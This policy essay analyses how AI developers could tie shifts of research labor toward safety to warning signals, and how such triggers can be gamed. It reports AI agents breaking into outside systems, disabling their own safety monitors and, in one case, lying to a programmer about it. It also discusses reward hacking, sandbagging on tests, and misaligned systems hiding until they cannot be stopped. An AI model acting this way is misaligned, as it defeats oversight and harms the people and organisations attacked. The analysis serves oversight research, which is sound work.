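About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is the closest either company has come to describing a labor trigger, since the shift was large and quick and had a release condition. But the signal was growing capability and exposure, and Anthropic reports no increase in alignment research labor.

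By April, Anthropic's reviewers could no longer keep up with reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. Some training runs had also accidentally used a model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide what it is thinking. In a less publicized step that did benefit alignment, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments. Near misses inside the company thus led it to move labor toward something like alignment work, while the incidents that made the news led mostly to better containment.

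### How long incidents stay hidden

| Incident | Happened | Company or tester noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | After August 31 |
| First of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | Late July | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
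| Agents act on the internet in UK government tests | July | July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI agents disable monitors | October 3 and 6 | By October 20 | October 20 |

The delays range from days to more than seven months. Anthropic found its April incident only because another company had found one. In a letter, US Representative Casar's office points out that Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

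Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. OpenAI reportedly noticed in August and notified the government in September. If so, a trigger based on that notification would have fired about three months after the access.

How many incidents a company knows about also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and missed a set that contained the January incident. It later widened the search to 481 million and found nothing else as severe. OpenAI, in its own review, has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A jump in the count may therefore mean that the agents got worse or that a company searched more thoroughly.

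Detection seems to be improving. The two October incidents described in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) became public within 17 days. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it tuned some of its monitors with hindsight. A day's warning is enough to stop an attack but too short to move researchers to safety work.

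### The chance of no warning

Danger may also arrive before any visible incident. If visible incidents occur independently, at an average of r a month, then over t months:

chance of no incident = e^(−r × t)

If danger is 8 months away and warning incidents occur at a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance of seeing none before then is e^(−0.8), or 45%. At 0.5 a month, it is e^(−4), or about 2%.

These figures assume that people notice and respond to an incident immediately. If it takes 3 months to notice one, as with Anthropic's April incident, only incidents in the first 5 months are noticed before the danger arrives. If the developer then needs 3 months to respond, only those in the first 2 months lead to any extra safety work.

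| Incidents a month | None in 8 months | None noticed in time | None in time for extra safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 61% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 29% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 37% |
| 1 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 14% |

The delays matter more than the formula does. At 0.5 a month, the reassuring 2% becomes 37%.

Incidents also tend to share causes, which makes long gaps between them more likely. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. If incidents came in groups of three but still averaged 0.5 a month, the chance of none in 8 months would be 26% instead of 2%. From January to June, Anthropic disclosed no break-ins by Claude, although at least two had happened.

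If incidents occur at a rate of 0.5 a month, a trigger that fires on every incident goes off about every two months, whether or not danger is near. If the trigger requires a serious incident and only one in five is serious, the rate falls to 0.1 a month and the chance of no warning rises back to 45%. Counting several near misses as one serious incident seems like a reasonable compromise, provided the company looks for near misses equally hard every month.

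### Whether incidents move institutions

Optimists expect people who ignore arguments about future AI to react when something goes wrong. Events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI halted training twice, Anthropic reviewed its own records because of a rival's failure, and US agencies wrote guidance on incidents that originate with AI agents themselves. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers.

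But the strongest government response was voluntary guidance, and Trump said after his meeting with Xi that the US would not be "putting on brakes". The companies mainly repaired what had failed, such as isolation and monitoring, and then resumed. That may well have been the right first step, but it is also how an institution responds when it regards an incident as only a fault to fix. A labor trigger is useful only if the institution also treats the incident as evidence about the next model.

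People can also get used to incidents. The responders who let the test continue on June 27 had seen agents doing something strange that hadn't yet hurt anyone. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. OpenAI says it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, which is honest, but a company that expects pauses can learn to treat them as routine. In October, Anthropic described further unauthorized actions with little real-world impact, several of them during regular use. Such news would have been shocking in June, but by October it had become familiar.

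A written threshold partly addresses this, because the tenth near miss counts toward it as much as the first, even if nobody is surprised. Events in 2026 suggest that without a threshold, companies do respond to incidents quickly, but they shift effort for only a few weeks, and mostly toward security.

### Whether a capable system would show any

A misaligned system that understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Visible incidents would then come from weaker or clumsier systems and would become rarer as models became more dangerous. Training could make this problem worse if developers remove only the misbehavior they catch.

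In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. The October cases are less reassuring. One agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI doesn't know whether its agents were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring.

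The large number of runs is a reason to expect some slips. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of visible misbehavior, a million runs would produce about ten cases. To hide a tendency to misbehave, every copy would have to hold back every time, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach couldn't agree on whether to take part. But copies of a more capable model might share the same good judgment about when to hold back, in which case a million runs would reveal little more than a single run.

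Monitors can also fail without any plan to deceive them. Anthropic found that its offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning led them to treat the episode as a simulation.

A falling incident rate is also hard to interpret. In a simulated replay of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may be better at recognizing a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result generalizes. A few months without incidents is therefore a poor reason to lower the safety share, even though incidents are a good reason to raise it.

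### Why incidents persuade people and come late

A break-in by an AI model can alarm more people than a test score, which alarms only those who believe the test resembles the real world. A break-in has a victim, and a member of Congress who doesn't understand benchmarks can still ask why it took three months to discover. It also settles several disputes, because it shows that a model could do harm, that it would do so, and that the safeguards failed.

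This also makes the signal late, because all of those things have to be true before the incident can happen. OpenAI had rated a model High in cyber about five months before the Hugging Face breach. It linked its agents to the breach on July 20, and 18 days later, on August 7, it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. If it had started from the signs in late May, it would have had about ten weeks, still less than the hypothetical developer's three months.

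Faster detection would save most of the time that could be recovered. If Anthropic had found its January incident immediately and told the rest of the industry, a shared trigger would have fired more than five months before the breach of Hugging Face. With three months for the response, that would have left more than two months for extra safety work before the breach.

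## How developers can game, delay or redefine a trigger

The developer that measures a signal usually also loses labor for its other work when the trigger fires. In the running example, a shift takes 35 units of labor a month away from capability research or other work, so each month of delay lets the developer keep 35 units for that work. With an 8-month lead and a 3-month response, firing the trigger two months late cuts the extra safety work from 175 units to 105.

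Anthropic said it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 partly because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, that reaching such a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause.

A developer can delay a trigger without lying. Suppose it makes four debatable choices about how to test a model, and each one lowers the measured capability by 20%. A reviewer who looked at any one of these choices might find it reasonable, but together they lower the measured capability to 41% of the true value (0.8⁴). This delays the trigger by about 1.3 doublings, or 5 months if capability doubles every 4 months. The 8-month lead falls to less than 3 months, so the hypothetical developer gets no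 extra safety work.

### Six choices under the developer's control

| Choice | How it can delay or weaken the shift | Honest reason for the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which test to use | Pick the measure that moves least | Every test leaves something out |
| How hard to elicit | Give the model few attempts or poor tools | Full elicitation takes staff and compute |
| When to test | Leave out the newest internal models | A thorough report needs a cutoff date |
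| How to read an unclear result | Treat "we can't tell" as "not yet" | Acting on every doubt causes false alarms |
| Where to put the threshold | Move it as models approach | Early thresholds were often badly chosen |
| What counts as safety work | Relabel work that people already do | Much research helps both safety and capability |

The choice of analysis can determine whether a trigger is met. METR's November assessment found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so anyone who chose the method after seeing the results could have put the company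 above or below it. METR offers two innocent explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Outsiders can rarely tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's best performance, and Anthropic's policy has not set a numerical standard for that effort since 2024. An outside tester could repeat some of the tests with its own tools and report how its scores differ from the developer's. Models may also recognize tests or underperform in them, so even a developer that tried hard can get a misleadingly low score.

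Timing matters because companies use their best models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's August Risk Report described its models as of July 15, so two of the three finished too late to be included.

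Anthropic's policy has a related weakness. The company must publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model within 30 days of determining that the model is unusually risky, so taking three months to make that determination would push the deadline back by three months.

An unclear result can look more certain in a public report, as Anthropic's August report shows. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97.

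In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed." Anthropic's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but its public wording left out the doubt. A labor trigger has to specify how sure the developer must be that the threshold has been crossed. In the false-alarm example, a 5% probability justified a shift, so "plausible" would have been more than enough to trigger one.

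In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. This was probably an oversight, and METR accepted the report's overall conclusion based on other evidence. A developer could prevent such errors by deciding in advance how to count missing answers.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic has revised its policy too often for most people to follow, but it publishes a changelog that explains the changes. The table shows how the threshold for AI systems that act or do research on their own has changed across these revisions.

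| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that could replicate and adapt on its own would require stronger safeguards | – |
| October 2024 | That ability became a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation; Anthropic added a threshold for significantly advancing AI development | The original level didn't justify the stronger safeguards; AI research ability could outpace evaluation |
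| March 2025 | The research threshold split into fully automating entry-level research work and dramatically accelerating AI progress | To clarify which levels need more than the current safeguards |
| February 2026 | One threshold replaced both: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a rewrite, mainly because overall risk also depends on rivals |
| April 2026 | Models could meet it by replacing all research staff, or through a doubling of the pace expected without AI's help | To reflect the original intent better |
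| July 2026 | The pace must also be double the fastest earlier one, and further acceleration must be likely rather than just possible | To capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The 2024 change looks like an honest correction. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it replaced the old trigger with one closer to the danger it was worried about. The 2025 split improved early warning, since AI would presumably automate entry-level work well before it doubled the pace of progress. But the same update dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before models reached the level below. Anthropic argued that thresholds don't fall into neat groups, but without the commitment it could choose its tests later, when it knew more about the likely results.

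The February 2026 rewrite is harder to defend on this point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the entry-level threshold just as Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold. Reaching the entry-level threshold would have committed Anthropic to an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

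Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy contains no real commitments. Anthropic promises a "strong argument" for safety in some cases but decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He also wants a threshold somewhere between what Opus 4.6 can do and the start of runaway progress. He relays another person's objection that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, it has shown that voluntary self-governance doesn't work.

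Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, but they became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause when a pause was due, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was at least honest. The rewrite also introduced regular Risk Reports, which cover some internal models, and weakened none of the existing safeguards. This is a good defense of dropping the pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also needed to remove an early threshold for research, when it still accepts that earlier thresholds may be sensible.

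Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced a fixed baseline, progress from 2018 to 2024, with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. A company can always revise that expectation. The change also had an advantage, since the actual pace of progress is easier to measure than what one model "could" do. Anthropic called the April edits mostly clarifications but acknowledged that this change was partly substantive.

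Anthropic's July revision, Version 3.4, added one condition and tightened another, which can only make the threshold harder to meet. It took effect on July 8, a week before METR thinks the company may already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the harder version met on November 10, even though the revision looks like moving the goalposts.

### The November declaration

The declaration appeared in a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, and Zinner traces its development over three drafts. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. By November 10, it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on current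 ones. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, that this model hasn't met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain.

Anthropic activated this trigger early, based on a forecast, when it could probably have waited for another model or two. That is strong evidence that it didn't revise the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. Legal risk may have encouraged the early activation, since a company that hides a material fact from investors can be sued. A developer that wanted its labor trigger taken seriously could report the reading in its securities filings as well as on its blog.

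Outsiders still can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR reports that the evidence Anthropic had it redact included forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

Outsiders can't tell from a revised threshold alone whether the company learned something or wanted to escape an obligation. Internal records would help most, because dated test results could show whether a model was already close to the old threshold when staff first proposed the change. If it was, outsiders should be suspicious. If the proposal came first, the company's stated reason is more believable.

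Honest corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to reach. Anthropic's July revision made its threshold harder to reach, and so did the February merger for anyone who had relied on the lower of the two levels. The April change could make it easier or harder, depending on how Anthropic estimates the pace without AI. This pattern is consistent with evasion, but also with Anthropic having originally set its thresholds too low.

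The best way to test a revised threshold would be to report against both the old and new versions for a while. If Anthropic had stated in each of its next two Risk Reports whether its models met the old entry-level threshold, readers could have seen what the revision changed in practice. Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archive preserves the original wording and target date of goals it has completed or significantly changed.

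UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering a policy update to keep frontier model development under human control. The update may well make the policy stricter, but it would be another test because it would be the first revision since the company declared the threshold met. In a post on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the event. He wants developers to honor thresholds even then. This seems right for a labor trigger, because an unnecessary shift does far less harm than teaching everyone that thresholds move. A developer could immediately adopt changes that make its trigger more sensitive and delay all other changes by six months.

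### What counts as safety work

A trigger that fires on time can still fail if the developer meets the required safety share by relabeling existing work. Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 units of labor go to safety research, 10 to security and monitoring, and 15 to making models follow instructions better, which customers also pay for. If the developer counts all three as safety, the safety share rises from 5% to 30% without anyone changing jobs. To reach a required share of 40%, the developer then has to move only 10 units of labor instead of 35.

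Monitoring is the hardest case because it grows with automation. According to Business Today, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. One system checks every action before an agent carries it out, and another reviews the work afterward. These checks clearly make the company safer, but a developer that counts monitoring as safety work can report a higher safety share without doing any safety research. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, takes about 20% extra compute, which alone would give a safety share of 17% for the monitored work (0.2 / 1.2).

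Anthropic's stricter count treats work that helps safety and capabilities equally as capability work, and a company could raise its published safety share a lot just by counting that work as safety work instead. The trigger should therefore require a rise of 35 percentage points rather than a level of 40%, and the developer should calculate the old and new shares by the same definition. In the example, the broad definition would put the starting share at 30%, so the developer would have to reach 65%.

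A count of hours can also hide a drop in quality. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received the oldest hardware, and a developer could give its safety teams last year's model while capability researchers use the newest. A labor trigger should specify that safety projects get the same models and compute priority as other research. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would be close to a minimum safety share. They consider such a commitment a relatively cheap way to increase accountability.

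### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some policies allow the developer to do less if a competitor does. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Rodriguez omits these conditions on her podcast for 80,000 Hours when she summarizes the clause as cutting corners because someone else did. The conditions do limit OpenAI, but under the last one, a careless rival's safeguards become the new minimum.

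The exceptions in Anthropic's policy have grown over time. In 2023, it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it also allowed this if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have to lobby the US government for regulation. Under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promises a lower level of protection by default and goes higher if it has a clear lead or if its competitors also have strong safeguards.

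The argument for such clauses is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. Suppose four developers each create a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, or about 8% in total. If one of them halves its own risk by slowing down, the total falls to about 7%. But if it loses the lead to a careless rival whose risk then rises from 2% to 4%, the total is about 9%, so slowing down has increased the overall risk. Automation strengthens the argument. As Rodriguez explains, a rival whose AI does all of its research might make several months of progress during a one-month pause, so the gap would grow.

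The argument is weaker for a labor shift than for a pause. A developer that moves labor to safety keeps building models, though more slowly, and can publish what it learns. If its results cut every rival's risk by a fifth, the total risk in the example would fall from about 9% to 7.4%, which is lower than before the shift. A developer also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from very little information, and it has a strong incentive to judge them unfavorably. Two developers could also each use the other's exception to justify their own.

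Anthropic's commitments don't address what may be the most likely situation. Mowshowitz points out that they have no entry for when Anthropic lacks a significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. If its case for doing so relied heavily on the risk that others were creating anyway, the policy would require approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If industry-wide risk was high, Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to get better regulation.

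These procedures at least make the exception visible. A labor trigger could go further and make only part of the shift depend on rivals. For example, the hypothetical developer might raise the safety share to 20% regardless of what others do, and to 40% if its two main competitors commit to the same.

### When developers declared a threshold anyway

Developers don't always give in to the incentive to stay silent. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber and restricted what it could sell as a result. Anthropic adopted weapons safeguards while still unsure whether it needed them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin with a list of expensive choices, including very aggressive biology filters and the delay of Claude Mythos. Calvin's list includes the abandoned promises of February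 and a separate, weaker compliance framework that doesn't bind Anthropic's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples cost the company a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold also advertises that the model is powerful, which offsets some of the expense. Moving researchers off the next model has no such benefit, so a developer might declare promptly and save money on the response.

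Anthropic's steps in November were substantial but did not remove this worry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This let it move more people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

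This is the closest any developer has come to declaring a threshold and then moving labor. But Amodei described the delay as proactive, and the news report doesn't connect it to the threshold or give the number of people who moved. As in April, most of the labor seems to have gone to security rather than alignment.

### What outsiders can see

METR had unusually good access for its assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR received a lot more than it had expected. An evaluator with this access could detect most of the manipulations in the table, including a convenient choice of test or the omission of internal models. It could probably also check the safety share,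 which mostly requires data on headcount and compute usage.

But the value of access depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but they could hardly have noticed evidence that the report left out. For the larger assessment, METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether they affected its findings.

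METR takes no money for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator that depends on a company for access still has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the report's redactions hide information important to judging the risk. The November declaration was based on future models, so this requirement may not apply yet. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review anyway. Anthropic has also promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, which is separate from the assessment METR completed in October.

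Employees can see some things that a visiting evaluator can't, including how a decision was made. Anyone at Anthropic who read the private August report could have noticed that the public version sounded more confident. The July revision reduced the number of employees who can make such comparisons, because Anthropic now only has to share fully unredacted reports with 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change.

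Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. This separate channel matters because the officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. California's SB 53 (2025) adds legal protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Even so, a whistleblower can expose a false statement more easily than a generous interpretation of an unclear result.

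The same law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to justify significant changes within 30 days, and Williams and Freund note that it also mandates quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These requirements make it difficult for a developer to revise its framework silently. But an auditor working from a published framework can establish only that the developer followed its own rules, not that the rules were good. Anthropic's annual outside review has the same limit because it covers procedure rather than results.

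*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave or reinterpret it if responding to a trigger became expensive. Board committees can see everything and have the power to move labor toward safety, but they answer to the shareholders who would pay for the shift.

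Redaction is less of a problem for a trigger than for a public report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. A labor trigger only requires a conclusion about whether the signal has reached the threshold. The developer could agree in advance to give an evaluator the full data and let it decide. It would also agree to raise the share of research labor spent on safety if the evaluator finds that the signal has reached the threshold, or can't rule it out within 30 days. Rivals would learn nothing about how the developer trains its models, and withholding evidence would make the trigger more likely to fire.

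## One jump at a threshold or a gradual rise

Once somebody has declared a reading, the rule still has to turn it into a safety share. A step rule raises the share once, when the signal reaches a threshold. A ramp rule raises it gradually as the signal rises. Let x be the signal, such as the measured speedup of AI research, and let the share go from 5% to 40%:

step rule: share = 5% if x is below the threshold, and 40% otherwise

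ramp rule: share = 5% + 35% × (x − a) / (b − a), for x between a and b

The ramp stays at 5% below a and at 40% above b. If the step is at a speedup of 2.0 and the ramp runs from 1.0 to 2.0, then at a speedup of 1.5 the share is 5% under the step rule and 22.5% under the ramp rule.

### Whether a constant share could be enough

Both rules have to improve on keeping the share at 5%, and the argument for a constant share is better than it may sound. Ryan Greenblatt made it in a comment on Michael Dickens's forum post *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment and keeps doing so once its AI systems match people, its alignment workforce gets more capable as the problem gets harder. If AI multiplied the hypothetical developer's labor by ten, a constant 5% would provide 50 units a month in today's terms, more than the 40 units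 a full shift would provide today.

With a constant share s, the balance between the two kinds of research depends only on how much AI helps each:

safety work / capability work = s / (1 − s) × (gain in safety research / gain in capability research)

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the same idea in terms of two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up capability research in one and the work that keeps people safe in the other.

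Greenblatt thought the second loop might be faster. Safety research seems limited more by labor than by compute, and some of it can be pure theory. It might also find a method that keeps working as systems get stronger, while capability research only keeps finding better algorithms. Another commenter cited an Anthropic interpretability paper as a counterexample. By that paper's estimate, finding every feature in a model (every internal pattern that represents a concept) would take much more compute than training the model did.

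Greenblatt hedged his argument heavily. Whether 5% is enough depends on how hard alignment is compared with capability research, and he guessed that the chance of success keeps rising with the resources spent. He also thought pausing capability research for even a few years at roughly human-level AI would help enormously. So he could consistently believe that 5% might be enough and still want a shift.

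Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be, because capability may outrun alignment. He mainly doubts that companies will use the AI labor for safety at all, since they assign only a small percentage of their current human researchers to alignment. A company could reply that today's systems aren't dangerous yet and that it will shift labor when they are. Dickens finds this harder to believe because he thinks the companies are already reckless. His doubt is a good argument for writing the shift down in advance. Still, no rule about shares would satisfy him completely, because he objects in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* to relying on slightly superhuman AI for most of the alignment work.

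A constant share could also be higher than 5%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines fixed minimums, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 25% of compute for published safety research. Such a rule keeps development dates predictable, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody has measured. Steps and ramps have the same weakness, since the 40% they reach may not be enough.

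### The same error under both rules

Suppose AI makes research 2.1 times as fast, but the developer reports 10% less, or 1.89. The step rule then leaves the safety share at 5%, while the ramp rule raises it to 36%. An accurate report would have raised it to 40% under either rule, so the error reduces safety work by 35 units a month under the step rule and by about 4 under the ramp rule.

| True speedup | Reported speedup | Share under the step (with an accurate reading) | Share under the ramp (with an accurate reading) |
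|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.44 | 5% (5%) | 20% (26%) |
| 1.8 | 1.62 | 5% (5%) | 27% (33%) |
| 2.1 | 1.89 | 5% (40%) | 36% (40%) |
| 2.3 | 2.07 | 40% (40%) | 40% (40%) |

Under the step rule, the error makes no difference at most speedups, but where it does, the share is wrong by the full 35 points. The ramp makes the share slightly wrong nearly all the way up. If the true speedup rises by 0.1 a month, the step happens 2.2 months late and the developer loses 78 units of safety work. With the ramp, the developer loses 58 units, spread over a year, so the ramp is still better, but by much less than you would expect from the 1.89 reading.

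Part of the ramp's advantage is that it starts earlier. With the same steady rise in speedup, a step at 1.5 moves as much labor as the ramp does by the time the speedup reaches 2.0. At a reported speedup of 1.89, that earlier step would already have raised the share to 40%. A developer that worries about errors near 2.0 can therefore lower the threshold instead of switching to a ramp.

### Why a jump invites readings just below it

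Economists have studied this problem in taxes. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) distinguish a kink, where the tax rate on the next dollar jumps, from a notch, where the total tax jumps. A rule that shifts labor in one jump creates a notch, and a rule that shifts it gradually has a kink where the rise starts and another where it ends.

Kleven and Waseem (2012) used tax records from Pakistan in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* and found that notches give taxpayers very strong reasons to report incomes just below the cutoff, which leaves a gap above it. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, describes a range of incomes above many notches that nobody should choose, because anyone in that range would be better off earning slightly less.

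The step rule creates a range like this for a developer that cares only about capability research. At a speedup just under 2.0, the developer has 95 units of labor on capability, equivalent to 190 units before AI. At 2.0 it has 60 units, equivalent to 120. Capability output would not return to 190 until the speedup reached about 3.2. Under the ramp, the same output climbs from 95 to about 120 and then stays nearly level until the speedup passes 2.0, so the developer never faces a sudden loss.

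The ramp still leaves an incentive to report a low speedup. Anywhere on the ramp, reporting a speedup 0.01 lower keeps 0.35 units of labor a month from moving to safety. Under the step rule, the same change makes no difference at most speedups, but it keeps back 35 units when the reading is exactly 2.0. Staff are more likely to argue over a debatable choice of test when 35 units depend on it than when 0.35 do.

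People also bunch at kinks when they can adjust what they report, as companies in Pakistan did. Each company paid tax on its profit or its turnover, whichever tax was higher. Suppose the rates were 35% of profit and 0.7% of turnover. A company whose profit is above 2% of turnover can save tax by overstating its costs, but only until its reported profit falls to 2%. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* reports large bunching at the actual kink. Companies had little reason to change their real business there, so the bunching mostly reflected evasion. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014) estimated from it that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income, because turnover is harder to misreport than profit.

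This suggests that, for a labor trigger, the choice of signal may matter more than whether the shift happens in one jump or gradually. A developer can skew an estimate of its own speedup more easily than a count from its compute records, although the count may be a weaker indicator of danger.

Outsiders would also struggle to spot the bunching. Tax researchers can compare thousands of taxpayers, and even then Anagol and colleagues find that taxpayers bunch around kinks rather than exactly at them. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so a single report of 1.89 would not prove bunching. Outsiders would have better grounds for suspicion if several developers reported figures between 1.8 and 2.0 for a year and none reported 2.1.

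A jump can also lead people to raise their numbers when they gain something by crossing the threshold. *Buenas Notches* cites research on charities that recognize donors by bracket, where gifts cluster at the bottom of each bracket, and a similar pattern among blood donors in Italy. If a government subsidized compute for developers with a safety share of at least 25%, a company at 22% might add three percentage points, or at least relabel that much other work as safety.

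### What a jump does better

A step rule is easier to state and check than a ramp. An auditor needs the date the signal reached the threshold and the safety share before and after. Under a ramp, the signal and the required share both move every month. If staff can measure the share only to within three percentage points, nobody can prove that a manager who is three points behind has broken the rule.

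A step is also harder to postpone than a ramp. In the example with a steady rise, the ramp moves 3.5 units of labor a month, which managers can easily put off until the next model is finished. Moving 35 units at once requires senior people to decide openly, and everyone in the company will notice if they don't.

Concentrated effort can also be more valuable. Gan compares schedules for safety's share of compute that all take the same amount of service away from customers. The schedules run from the point where AI has automated coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

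| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
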